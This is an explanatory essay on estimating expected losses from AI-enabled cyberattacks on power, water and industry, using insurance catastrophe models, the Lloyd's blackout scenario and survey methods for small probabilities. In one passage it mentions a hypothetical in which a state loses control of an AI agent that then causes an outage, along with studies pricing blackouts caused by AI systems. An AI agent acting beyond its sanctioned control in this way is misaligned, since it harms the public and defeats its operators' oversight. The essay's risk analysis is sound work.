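# Estimating expected losses from AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure when the worst outcomes are very unlikely

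## What an expected loss is and why rare disasters weigh on it

The expected loss from a hazard is the average of all the losses it could cause in a period, usually a year, each weighted by its probability. A 10% chance of losing $1 billion adds $100 million to the expected loss. A 0.1% chance of losing $1 trillion adds $1 billion. The trillion-dollar loss is a hundred times less likely but adds ten times as much, because it is a thousand times larger.

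Researchers now estimate expected losses from AI-enabled attacks on power, water, transport and industry. They ask experts and practised forecasters how likely various amounts of damage are, and turn the answers into a single figure. Much of that figure can come from an event that nobody has seen and whose probability nobody can measure. How much to trust the figure therefore depends on where the estimate of that small probability came from.

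Some of the damage would be cyber-physical, meaning harm to equipment, physical services or people through the computers that control physical processes, such as opening valves, spinning turbines and routing power. Fortune (2026) reported that someone caused a blackout in Venezuela on 3 January 2026 by manipulating the grid's control systems, and that no bomb had hit the transmission towers. Software that wipes a company's files can also cost billions, but the loss is cyber-physical only if a pump, a breaker or a production line stops as a result.

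### Losses, probabilities and periods

Each loss and probability in the sum covers a specific period. The loss per year is the total damage a hazard does in one year, and the probability per year is the chance that a loss of a given size occurs in that year. A probability is hard to interpret without its period, because a yearly chance of 0.1%, if it stays constant, comes to about 1% over a decade.

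Suppose that the two losses above are the only possible ones and never fall in the same year.

| Outcome in a year | Probability | Loss | Contribution to the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 89.9% | $0 | $0 |
| Large loss | 10% | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| All outcomes | 100% | | $1.1 billion |

We can think of the total as the average loss across 10,000 possible versions of the coming year. About 1,000 of them contain the large loss and ten contain the catastrophe. The losses add up to $11 trillion, an average of $1.1 billion per version. Insurers do almost exactly this with simulated hurricanes and earthquakes. The NAIC's *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024), written for US state insurance regulators, describes adding up the losses from every simulated year and dividing by the number of years. Insurers call the result the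 average annual loss.

They also want to know how often losses pass a given size. The exceedance probability of an amount is the chance that the loss in a period is at least that amount. In the table, it is 0.1% for $1 trillion and 10.1% for $1 billion, which includes the 0.1% chance of the catastrophe. The loss can be from the year's worst single event or from all its events together, and the NAIC keeps separate curves for the two. This distinction also matters for cyberattacks, since there may be several in one year. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied malicious software that spreads by itself and destroys data. They asked respondents for both the chance of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more and the damage from all such attacks in the year.

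The return period is one divided by the annual exceedance probability, which gives about 10 years for the billion-dollar loss and 1,000 years for the trillion-dollar one. The term is easy to misread as a fixed interval between events. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that a 100-year flood is one that a river has a 1% chance of matching or exceeding in any one year, so two can come in consecutive years. The term is even easier to misread for AI-enabled attacks, because a new AI model may change the odds within months. A return period of 1,000 years then means only a 0.1% chance in one particular year, and the chance may be different in later years.

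### Most years fall far below the average

The expected loss is the mean of the losses in the table, $1.1 billion. The median loss, which half of all years do not exceed, is zero, and so is the most likely loss. Losses are below the mean in 99.9% of years, including years with the $1 billion loss.

Losses with this lopsided shape are common in disaster insurance. Sly and Ma (2013), in *Modeling Fundamentals*, a series from the catastrophe-modelling firm AIR Worldwide, describe an imaginary fault that ruptures exactly once every 500 years and does $1 million of damage each time. Its average annual loss is $2,000, although the loss in any given year is either zero or $1 million. They also compare California with the New Madrid zone of the central United States, where large earthquakes are much less frequent. Losses rarer than once in 500 years make up about 15% of the average annual loss in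 California and more than 80% in New Madrid. Fifty years of careful loss records would therefore probably be useful for estimating California's average but nearly useless for estimating New Madrid's.

Although the median loss is closer to what people will experience, anyone who has to compare hazards, or total them across a country, will want the mean, or expected loss, because medians do not add up. Suppose ten independent utilities each have a 10% yearly chance of losing $1 billion. The median loss of each is zero, so the medians sum to zero, even though at least one utility has its billion-dollar loss in about two years out of three. Their expected losses of $100 million each sum correctly to $1 billion for the group, and would do so even if the utilities tended to fail together.

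A drawback of the expected loss is that it is extremely sensitive to the smallest probability in the sum. Changing the 0.1% in the table to 0.01% lowers the expected loss from $1.1 billion to $200 million, and changing it to 1% raises the expected loss above $10 billion. The median is zero in all three cases.

### Why past losses cannot supply the small probability

Hydrologists at the Geological Survey estimate how often a river reaches a given level from the highest flow measured at a gauge each year. Suppose an analyst tried the same with the losses in the table and had fifty years of records. The catastrophe would have a 95% chance of being missing from them, and the recorded average would then be near $100 million a year, about one-eleventh of the true figure. If the catastrophe did occur within the fifty years, the recorded average would exceed $20 billion a year, which is far too high.

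Insurers that judged their risks from past claims underestimated the losses from Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992. They did not believe modellers who projected after the storm that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Those losses came to $15.5 billion, according to the NAIC, and helped drive several insurers into insolvency. The NAIC also warns that an average of past losses may be too high straight after a large hurricane.

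Bushfires in Australia show how much of an expected loss can come from events worse than any on record. They cost an average of 123 million Australian dollars a year from 1967 to 2011, while the model that Sly and Ma describe gives an average of roughly 200 million. Counting modelled losses only up to the worst fire on record, which the model treats as a 50-year event, lowers the modelled average to 127 million. So more than a third of the modelled average comes from fires worse than any in the record. The close match between 123 and 127 million supports the model only within the recorded range. For worse fires, the insurer relies on knowledge of wind, terrain and buildings.

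There is much less data on attacks on infrastructure. Matthew van der Merwe's 2026 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, estimates that a grid attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage. That is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has yet caused, so nobody can estimate its probability by extrapolating from past attacks. Unlike storms, attackers also choose their timing and targets, and their tools change. There is hardly any data on harm involving AI, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives this scarcity as the reason for using expert judgment.

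A record with no catastrophes is weak evidence even for choosing between candidate probabilities. If the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar loss is 0.1%, the chance of going fifty years without one is 95%. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, that figure rises to 99.5%. Fifty years without such a loss therefore barely favour the lower probability, although the catastrophe adds ten times less to the expected loss if the lower probability is correct.

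### Asking people instead

Where data are too few to estimate a probability, the estimate has to rely on judgment. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people, in which everyone answers the same precisely worded question and the organisers combine the answers by a rule they can state. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, describes elicitation as often expensive and slow, and the workshop's participants worried that few experts know both AI development and the field where the harm would occur. Many studies therefore also include superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, who know more about probabilities than the experts do but less about the technical subject.

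The simplest forecast to ask for is the chance of passing one threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June of that year, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would drive an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Spread evenly over the years, 62% is about 4% a year. We can't calculate an expected loss from that chance alone, because the threshold includes both an accident with 50 deaths and modest costs and a loss of trillions of dollars.

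To estimate an average loss, survey designers divide the range of losses into bins, such as $1 billion to $10 billion, and ask for the probability of each. Halstead and Righetti did this for the worms in their study, excluding physical damage. Assuming no further improvement in AI, their median superforecaster gave a 35% chance of total damage between $100 million and $1 billion in 2026, and a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If we use the lowest loss in each bin, the first answer adds $35 million to the expected loss and the second adds $1 billion. If we use the highest, both contributions are ten times larger, so the estimate depends heavily on which loss we choose within each bin. Either way, the second answer contributes almost thirty times as much as the first, even though the forecaster had the least experience to support it.

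The same survey asked for these probabilities twice, first assuming that AI improves no further and then assuming that it has gained a specified new capability, because a single total would not show how much of the risk is due to AI. The baseline is the risk without the AI capability in question, and the AI uplift is the risk that capability adds. Studies define the baseline differently. Halstead and Righetti use a world in which AI stops improving, so their baseline already includes any help today's models give attackers. Murray and colleagues use attackers who make little or no use of AI. The two studies' uplift estimates are therefore not directly comparable, even when both are in dollars per year.

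An increase in the chance of a rare catastrophe is also hard to notice. If a new capability doubled the annual chance of the catastrophe in the table from 0.1% to 0.2% and changed nothing else, the expected annual loss would rise from $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, but on average 998 years out of 1,000 would still pass without the catastrophe.

### Where the methods come from

Few of these methods were invented for AI. Engineers in the nuclear power industry developed probabilistic risk assessment, which computes the frequency of accidents from chains of component failures, and they asked specialists for the probabilities that operating data could not supply. Murray and colleagues do both. The catastrophe model, a simulation that turns a catalogue of possible disasters into a distribution of losses, comes from disaster insurance. The first such models date from the late 1980s, and insurers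 adopted them widely after Hurricane Andrew and the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California. The Delphi method comes from structured expert judgment. Dalkey and Helmer described it in 1963. Respondents answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the others' anonymous reasoning. Forecasting tournaments added scores, which help identify good forecasters. Scoring needs the most caution here because it requires questions that resolve. Halstead and Righetti point out that many of their own questions never will, since they concern hypothetical AI capabilities and very improbable events.

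Estimates of this kind usually follow the same steps. Analysts first define the damage, because forecasters' probabilities can't be combined if they have different losses in mind. They then elicit the probabilities and compute the expected loss from the bins. Because that figure depends heavily on a few small probabilities, they make a second estimate from scenarios, either by simulating possible catastrophes and their costs or by breaking an attack into factors that people can judge one at a time. They check both estimates against any outside evidence, such as insurers' models and the record of smaller attacks. The last step is to decide what to do about a loss that will probably not occur in any given year.

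## Defining the damage and putting a cost on it

*Business Blackout* (2015), a study by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, estimates the cost of a hypothetical cyberattack that leaves 93 million Americans without power. In the standard version of the scenario, insurers pay out $21 billion, businesses and households lose $61 billion, and the US economy loses $243 billion of output over five years. Lloyd's judged that such an attack has a return period of no more than 200 years, which means a yearly chance of at least 0.5%. At 0.5%, the blackout adds about $107 million a year to the expected loss if we count insurance claims, and $1.2 billion if we count lost output.

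So the choice of which losses to count can change the expected loss more than tenfold while the probability stays the same. Anyone asking for the probability must first define which losses count, over what area and period, and what role AI must have played.

### Which losses count

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) sorts the costs of cybercrime into four groups. Direct costs are money that ends up with criminals, response costs are spending on investigation and repair, and defence costs are spending on prevention. All other costs are indirect, including interrupted business, lost public services and deaths. The paper's estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide excludes indirect costs because estimating them depends more on subjective judgment.

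Counting only direct losses is sensible for fraud, but it would miss nearly all the cost of a blackout, which comes mostly from interrupted work. *Business Blackout* also counts the sales that firms lose while the power is off as direct losses, whereas Lukosiute and colleagues would call them indirect. Two forecasters who agree to count "direct losses" could therefore be estimating quite different sums, so it is better for a survey to list the losses to include.

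*Business Blackout* describes fatal summer heat in nursing homes and a sharp rise in road accidents, but none of its cost categories covers deaths. When US government agencies assess safety rules, they value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million each, 1,000 deaths would add $10 billion to the estimated loss.

The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage avoids converting deaths into dollars. But at $10 million per death, 50 deaths are valued at $500 million, or 1/200 of the damage threshold. Asking about deaths and dollars separately avoids this mismatch and lets readers choose their own value per death.

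Analysts can price milder harms too. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which puts costs on various AI failures, estimates that a rise of one percentage point in anxiety disorders among US adults would affect 2.74 million more people and cost $6.32 billion a year. A long blackout would presumably cause some anxiety as well, but almost no estimates of blackout costs include it.

### One event or a whole year of them

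*Business Blackout* quotes an estimate that ordinary power cuts cost the US roughly $96 billion a year, with two-thirds of that coming from interruptions of five minutes or less. A single blackout that cost as much would be a catastrophe, but the same loss spread over a year of ordinary power cuts is not usually called one.

Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20% increase in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year in losses. Those losses could also come from many small frauds. An anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, objected that attacks involving AI already cost far more than the $20 billion a year that counted as catastrophic. If that is right, asking whether the yearly total will reach that threshold means asking about something that has already happened. Asking about the largest single event avoids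 this problem.

A loss estimate needs a rule for where one event stops and another begins. In the summer of 2026 hackers attacked water systems across the US, including more than 30 in Minnesota, as McLaughlin reported in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) gives the wider count. These attacks could be counted as dozens of small events or one large one. A natural rule is to count attacks by the same attacker within a set period as one event, but that requires knowing who the attacker was. A security specialist told Axios, in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026), that he had only medium confidence that the same group had also shut down a British power plant.

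Damage can also cross borders. When hackers attacked refrigeration systems in French supermarkets in October 2026, they affected fridges in other European countries too, so a question about losses in France would cover only part of the damage. A question also needs two time limits, one for when the attack may happen and one for how long afterwards losses still count. *Business Blackout* counts lost output for five years, although power returns to most of the region within two weeks.

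### What makes an attack AI-enabled

Investigators rarely know for certain whether attackers used AI. One of the best-documented cases is an intrusion into a Mexican water utility between December 2025 and February 2026. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that researchers recovered a large collection of the attackers' materials and found that the attackers had relied on commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, also classifies the attack as AI-assisted but relies on a news article.

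Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the French supermarket attack was not an AI attack (Burrows, *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says*, 2026). Most attackers won't leave their files behind for researchers, so any count of AI-enabled attacks is probably too low.

A survey also needs a threshold for how much AI use makes an attack AI-enabled. If any use counts, the category will soon include almost every attack, because people who write software of any kind now use AI. A stricter threshold would count only damage that would not have happened without AI, but someone would then have to judge what the attackers could have done on their own, which will often be difficult. Horne's agency expects AI mostly to extend existing techniques, and when that makes an attack larger, it is hard to tell how much of the attack is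 due to AI.

Survey designers can avoid classifying attacks by asking about the damage from all attacks with and without a given AI capability, as Halstead and Righetti did for worms. But at most one of the two situations will ever exist, so nobody can check the resulting estimate of AI uplift against actual events.

Some outages could be accidental. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, suggested in Axios' *The Big One* that a state that had already broken into food or water systems might cause an outage by losing control of an AI agent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* puts a cost on a series of blackouts that AI systems cause without an attacker. An estimate for "attacks" should probably include Nakasone's case, because someone broke in, and exclude blackouts without an attacker. Other choices would also work, as long as the forecasters know which cases are counted.

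With these choices made, a question might read: "What is the probability that in 2027 a single cyberattack or coordinated campaign disrupts power, water, transport or industry in the US and causes at least $10 billion in repairs and lost output within twelve months, and that a named panel judges that AI did a substantial part of the attackers' work?" A separate question would cover deaths.

### From a blackout to a dollar figure

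The cost of a blackout depends first on how many people lose power and for how long. In the standard version of *Business Blackout*, about half the affected area has power again within three days, while parts of New York City wait up to two weeks. The total is equivalent to all 93 million people in the region losing power for 3.78 days, or about 350 million person-days.

The value of lost load is what a unit of electricity would have been worth to the people who didn't get it. Studies that Lloyd's cites put it at $10 to $50 per kilowatt-hour for industry. It is much lower for households, because they do not use electricity to earn income. The study's direct losses work out at a little over $6 per kilowatt-hour, which is more than 50 times what the power companies would have earned by selling the electricity. The region in the scenario uses about 28 kilowatt-hours per person per day, including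 factories and offices, so the losses come to about $173 per person per day.

The attack damages 50 generators, and insurers pay $633 million for them, only about 1% of the direct losses. The length of the outage matters more than the cost of replacing equipment. Some areas have no power for up to two weeks because utilities are reluctant to reconnect their generators until they know what damaged the others.

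Spillovers are the largest and least certain part of the cost. Ports close, water pumps stop, card payments fail, and factories in other states run out of parts. The Cambridge researchers assumed that consumption and labour productivity fall by half in the blacked-out region for as long as the outage lasts. The region has 29.5% of the US population, and 3.78 days is about 4% of a quarter, so national consumption and labour productivity fall by 0.61% for the quarter. The US economy then produced about $18 trillion a year, so 0.61% of a quarter's output is less than $30 billion. Most of the $243 billion therefore comes from other effects in their macroeconomic model, such as lost exports, weaker confidence and a slow recovery.

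The study also has two more severe versions, with longer outages and, in the extreme one, twice as many damaged generators.

| Measure of loss | Standard | Longer | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks until 90% of power is back | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Insurance claims | $21 billion | $40 billion | $71 billion |
| Direct losses | $61 billion | $130 billion | $223 billion |
| Output lost over five years | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |

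In a survey with tenfold bins, the extreme version would fall into three different bins depending on the measure.

Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher who used to run an insurance-industry database of catastrophes, thinks the headline figures are far too high. In *Lights Out* (2025), he points to the accidental blackout of 2003 in the northeastern US and Canada, which affected about 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion. He finds it hard to see how doubling the number of people affected could multiply the cost by more than 24.

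Duration is part of the answer. If the 2003 blackout lasted a day on average, scaling its cost up to 93 million people and 3.78 days gives up to $70 billion, which is close to the study's $61 billion of direct losses. The 2003 blackout therefore gives little reason to doubt the direct losses, but it doesn't support the other $180 billion or so, where Johansmeyer's doubts carry more weight.

### What a $100 billion attack would take

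In his July 2026 GovAI study of the US grid, Matthew van der Merwe works backward from $100 billion of damage to the attack that would cause it. His scenario, a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people, comes to 700 million person-days, so damage would have to average about $143 per person per day to reach $100 billion.

This amount is plausible. It is somewhat below the $173 in *Business Blackout*, even before adjusting for inflation, and a little over half of the about $250 that the US economy now produces per person per day. But it could be too low. *The Loss of Control Playbook* uses $10 per kilowatt-hour as its lower bound for the value of lost load. At 28 kilowatt-hours per person per day, that is $280, and the blackout would need to last only three and a half days to cost $100 billion.

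A factor of two is small compared with the gap between this scenario and anything that has happened. Van der Merwe puts that gap at four orders of magnitude, and we get roughly the same figure from the blackout in western Ukraine on 23 December 2015. It was the first blackout that investigators confirmed was caused by a cyberattack. It lasted about three hours and affected up to 225,000 customers, according to *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026). A customer is usually a household or business, so if each stands for two or three people, the blackout amounted to about 70,000 person-days. The $100 billion attack would have to cause 10,000 times as many.

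Van der Merwe looked for but did not find a single technical obstacle that explains the gap and that a more capable AI model might suddenly remove. The main constraint seems to be organisational. Attackers would need to combine many different skills and coordinate them against dozens or even hundreds of targets. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, similarly writes that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. Both problems are partly due to a shortage of skilled labour, which AI agents might relieve, so past failures may be a weaker guide to the future than they seem.

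AI developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and van der Merwe argues that the $100 billion scenario would be a poor threshold. An AI system that let less skilled attackers cause that much damage to the grid would probably pose more serious risks in other domains too. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but outside active conflict, the prospect of retaliation or escalation restrains them. It is therefore unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk.

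He considers $10 billion a more useful level, because attacks of that size appear qualitatively easier. At $143 per person per day, $10 billion corresponds to 10 million people without power for a week, or 50 million for about a day and a half. The latter is roughly the size of the 2003 blackout, so a loss this large has happened before, though by accident. An attack would still have to cause about a thousand times as much disruption as the Ukrainian one to reach it.

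A scenario that makes a poor threshold can still contribute a lot to the expected loss. A $100 billion attack contributes more than a $10 billion attack unless the smaller one is at least ten times as likely. We can't conclude that it is ten times as likely just from knowing that it is easier.

### The record of physical disruption

Few attacks have caused physical disruption, and the disruption has been brief or local. Johansmeyer reviewed 873 state-linked incidents between 2005 and 2023 in a Council on Foreign Relations database and found only eight attacks on energy infrastructure that destroyed data or amounted to sabotage. The table lists the best-known cases of physical disruption and two near misses.

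| Attack | Outcome | Known cost | AI involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | Damage to about 1,000 uranium centrifuges | – | No |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Up to 225,000 customers without power for about three hours | – | No |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour | – | No |
| Colonial Pipeline, US, May 2021 | Major fuel pipeline closed for about five days | Ransom of about $4.4 million, plus disruption | No |
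| Jaguar Land Rover, UK, 2025 | Car production stopped for weeks | Over $260 million in direct losses | None reported |
| Poland, December 2025 | Attack on energy plants, no mass outage | – | None reported |
| Mexican water utility, 2025–26 | Office network breached, control systems not | – | Yes |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | Blackout in Caracas | – | None reported |
| US water systems, summer 2026 | Boil-water notices, some plants run by hand | – | Possibly |
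| British power plant, July 2026 | Small generator shut for four days | – | Not established |
| French supermarkets, October 2026 | Refrigeration disrupted at nearly 400 stores | Millions of euros | No |

Costs are missing for most of these attacks, and the published ones are incomplete. Martin's *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (2026) gives the number of supermarkets affected, and China Daily's *Supermarket chains in France hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports millions of euros of damage to frozen food. That figure excludes damage from the fires that CBS News described in *Hackers turn up the heat in refrigerators at hundreds of supermarkets* (2026). Jaguar Land Rover's figure omits its suppliers' losses.

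One study estimated the cost of an attack about the size of the one in Ukraine if it hit a richer city. It put London's loss at between £20.6 million and £111.4 million in GDP, according to UK Construction Media. Even the higher figure is closer to Jaguar Land Rover's loss than to $10 billion.

Near misses don't show up in costs. According to Burrows, the attack in Poland would have left 500,000 people without electricity in winter if it had succeeded, whereas Newsday describes the targets as plants that heat the homes of almost 500,000 customers. Newsday also reports that an attack in Denmark in 2024 left some houses without water and that one in Norway in 2025 affected the flow from a dam. The British plant was so small that its shutdown never endangered the wider energy system, according to *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (The Irish Times,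 2026).

The table is of little use for estimating AI uplift. In the one case where AI use is well documented, the Mexican utility, Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* explains that the attackers failed to get into the control systems. The American case is less clear. Axios reported that US officials had warned of an AI-generated tool aimed at a type of device central to the attacks on water systems. Lyngaas's *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (2026) reported that some utilities issued boil-water notices and switched to manual operation, but ABC News found no widespread disruption to water supplies or treatment by early August.

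Cyberattacks without physical effects, such as the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, have cost far more than anything in the table, but Johansmeyer finds no cyber incident of any kind with losses above $40 billion. A $100 billion attack on the grid would therefore cost more than any cyberattack on record, including those outside the power sector.

### How large the loss could be

Lloyd's warns insurers not to think of cyberattacks as infinitely scalable. Attackers have to defeat every target's defences, they risk being identified and punished, and their victims act to limit the damage. Even in the extreme version of *Business Blackout*, the attack damages only 100 of the region's 676 large generators. Blackouts also tend to stay within one of the mainland US's three main grids, because the links between them are weak. Hospitals and companies with backup generators can keep working for a time.

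The size of the economy also limits how quickly losses can add up. The US produces about $31 trillion a year, or $85 billion a day. Losing $1 trillion of production would take about 12 days if all US production stopped, or about six weeks if it stopped only among the 93 million people in the Lloyd's scenario.

*Business Blackout* estimates losses of about $1 trillion in the extreme version of its scenario. The blacked-out region accounted for 32% of US output, or about $16 billion a day at the time. The study's direct losses are also about $16 billion per day of full outage, which is everything the region would have produced. The remaining $800 billion has to come from losses elsewhere or after the power is back. Some of that is plausible, because businesses may move away and investors may lose confidence. But factories can also make up for lost production by working overtime, which reduces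 the total.

However, an economy's output limits only how much output it can lose. An attack that destroyed buildings and machinery could cost more than the economy would have produced during the disruption, because a country's wealth is several times its annual GDP. Deaths can also push the total loss above that limit. At $10 million each, 100,000 deaths would count as a $1 trillion loss even if every factory reopened the next day. A month without any US production would cost about $2.6 trillion, so a survey that counts only lost US output could reasonably cap its top bin at a few trillion dollars. A survey that also puts a price on deaths would need a much higher cap.

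## Asking experts for very small probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to die out by 2100. Their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, it showed them examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

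Nothing had happened between the surveys to make extinction hundreds of thousands of times less likely. A $1 trillion loss would add $20 billion to the expected loss if its probability were 2%, but only about $33,000 if it were 1 in 30 million. Power grid specialists probably give steadier estimates than the public, but their answers can also depend on the question format, the answer scale and how a panel discusses the question.

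### Four question formats

Suppose we ask a grid engineer about the largest loss that a single cyberattack on US infrastructure will cause next year. The table shows one set of beliefs in four formats.

| Format | Question | The engineer's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bins | How likely is a loss in each range? | Below $1 billion: 97%; $1–10 billion: 2.4%; $10–100 billion: 0.5%; $100 billion–$1 trillion: 0.09%; above that: 0.01% |
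| Thresholds | How likely is a loss of at least this amount? | $1 billion: 3%; $10 billion: 0.6%; $100 billion: 0.1%; $1 trillion: 0.01% |
| Quantiles | What loss has a 1% chance of being exceeded? And a 0.1% chance? | About $5 billion; $100 billion |
| Conditional chain | How likely is a loss of $1 billion? If it gets that far, how likely is it to reach $10 billion, and so on? | 3%, then 20%, 17% and 10% |

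Halstead and Righetti's worm survey used bins, the format that makes the expected loss easiest to compute. The answers must total 100%, so software can catch mistakes. But the engineer has to divide the last 3% among four bins, and a form that accepts only whole percentages would record just one of her five answers correctly.

Threshold questions ask for exceedance probabilities directly. The answers only have to fall as the amount rises, and the designer can add a threshold without changing what the others mean. The probability of a bin is then the difference between two answers, so a small slip can cause a large error. If the engineer carelessly gave 0.1% for both $100 billion and $1 trillion, she would rule out every loss between them and, with each bin counted at its lowest loss, add $810 million to the expected loss.

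With quantiles, the survey designer sets the probability and the respondent estimates the loss. Respondents can't round 0.1% up to 1%, and engineers may find it easier to think about dollars than about thousandths. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares this format with bins, using 36 questions and 1,147 participants. Forecasters' accuracy was more consistent across questions with quantiles, so researchers needed fewer questions to measure it reliably. However, people made more errors with quantiles and seemed to misunderstand the task more often. The study used quantiles from 5% to 95%, so it is a poor guide to how people handle 0.1%.

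Older experiments on overconfidence are less encouraging. In the late 1960s Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges around quantities they did not know. The true value should fall outside a range from the 1% to the 99% quantile 2% of the time, but it did so more than 40% of the time. Ranges from the 0.1% to the 99.9% quantile should have missed 0.2% of the time, but they also missed about 40% of the time, because students had hardly widened them for a probability ten times smaller. Feedback reduced later groups' misses from 34% to 19%, still far above 2%. An engineer with the same habit would give similar figures for the 1% loss and the 0.1% loss, and both would probably be too low.

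A conditional chain keeps every answer in a range that people know from daily life. The engineer never has to say 0.01%, because the analyst gets it by multiplying 3%, 20%, 17% and 10%. But the errors multiply too, so if each of the four answers is double the true value, the product is sixteen times the true value. The later conditions are also hard to imagine. If an attack had already cost $100 billion, defences would have failed in ways that few engineers expected, and a further tenfold rise in losses might be much more likely than it seems today.

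For probabilities below 1%, thresholds are probably the best main format, with a chain as a check. A respondent whose answers in the two formats differ by a factor of ten does not yet have a stable estimate. This judgment is based on convenience and consistency, because none of the four formats has a good experimental record at 0.1%.

### How the bins change the answer

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that when a form divides the range of outcomes into bins, people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for each bin, a bias called partition dependence. They suggest that a typical respondent starts from equal shares and adjusts too little. Researchers can test for this bias by asking two groups the same question, dividing the low end of the range into more bins for one group and the high end for the other. Whichever end has more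 bins tends to get more probability.

The effect does not have to be large to ruin a tail estimate. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a stated probability as a mixture of what the person believes and an equal share for each bin, and their experiments support the model. In its simplest form,

stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × (1 / number of bins),

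where w is the weight on equal shares. Suppose the engineer has a w of just 1%. With five bins, her 0.01% for the top bin becomes 0.21%. Counting each bin at its lowest loss, her expected loss rises from $264 million to about $2.5 billion. Her 97% for the lowest bin falls only to about 96%, so she would be unlikely to notice anything wrong. Splitting that lowest bin into six narrower ones would roughly halve the error in the top bin, although nothing about the risk would have changed.

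Using thresholds does not remove the problem. If the engineer treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question, an equal share is 50%, and the same w turns her 0.01% into about 0.51%. The model adds the same half a percentage point at every threshold, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one answer from the next. Clemen and Ulu propose a correction based on a related property, which they call interior additivity. The top bin keeps its error because there is no higher threshold to subtract. Adding a threshold that no attack could reach, such as $1 quadrillion, more than all the wealth in the world, might help. Any answer above zero for that threshold would roughly measure the bias.

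Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, found that people who complete surveys online or in a workbook, without an interviewer, also anchor on their previous answers, even when the questionnaire is carefully designed. Half the panel should therefore start from the largest loss and half from the smallest, so that the organisers can at least see how much the order matters.

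### Percentages, odds and rounding

In its extinction surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute replaced percentages with "1 in X" and added examples of rare events at the same time. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) helps to separate the effects of these two changes. In three experiments, people estimated the chances of rare hazards on scales such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The choice of scale strongly affected the estimates. Showing people comparison risks did not weaken this effect, but it tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events. So both changes probably contributed to the fall in the extinction estimates.

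It is less clear that the lower answers were more accurate. When the institute removed the rarest examples from its list, several people chose the lowest number that remained, perhaps meaning only that extinction was very unlikely. Examples can also push an estimate up. When Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, she first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true value of about 1 in 50,000. Researchers can use events like these, whose rates are known, to test which scales and examples improve accuracy, but they cannot run the same test on extinction or a trillion-dollar cyberattack.

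At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Both groups should be less sensitive to the scale, since experts have thought more about the subject and superforecasters more about probability. But the public's estimate for AI-caused extinction changed by a factor of 600,000, and an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate 600-fold. The public's first answer for extinction from any cause, 5%, fell between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%, so a plausible-looking estimate is not evidence that the respondent would give a similar one on another scale.

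Rounding causes further errors. Someone who believes that a $1 trillion loss has a 0.03% chance might enter 0%, 0.1% or 1%. The belief adds $300 million to the expected loss, while the three entries add nothing, $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. In the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between 3% and 6% of the answers to each of four questions about extinction were exactly zero. Some of those forecasters may have thought the event impossible, and others may have rounded down.

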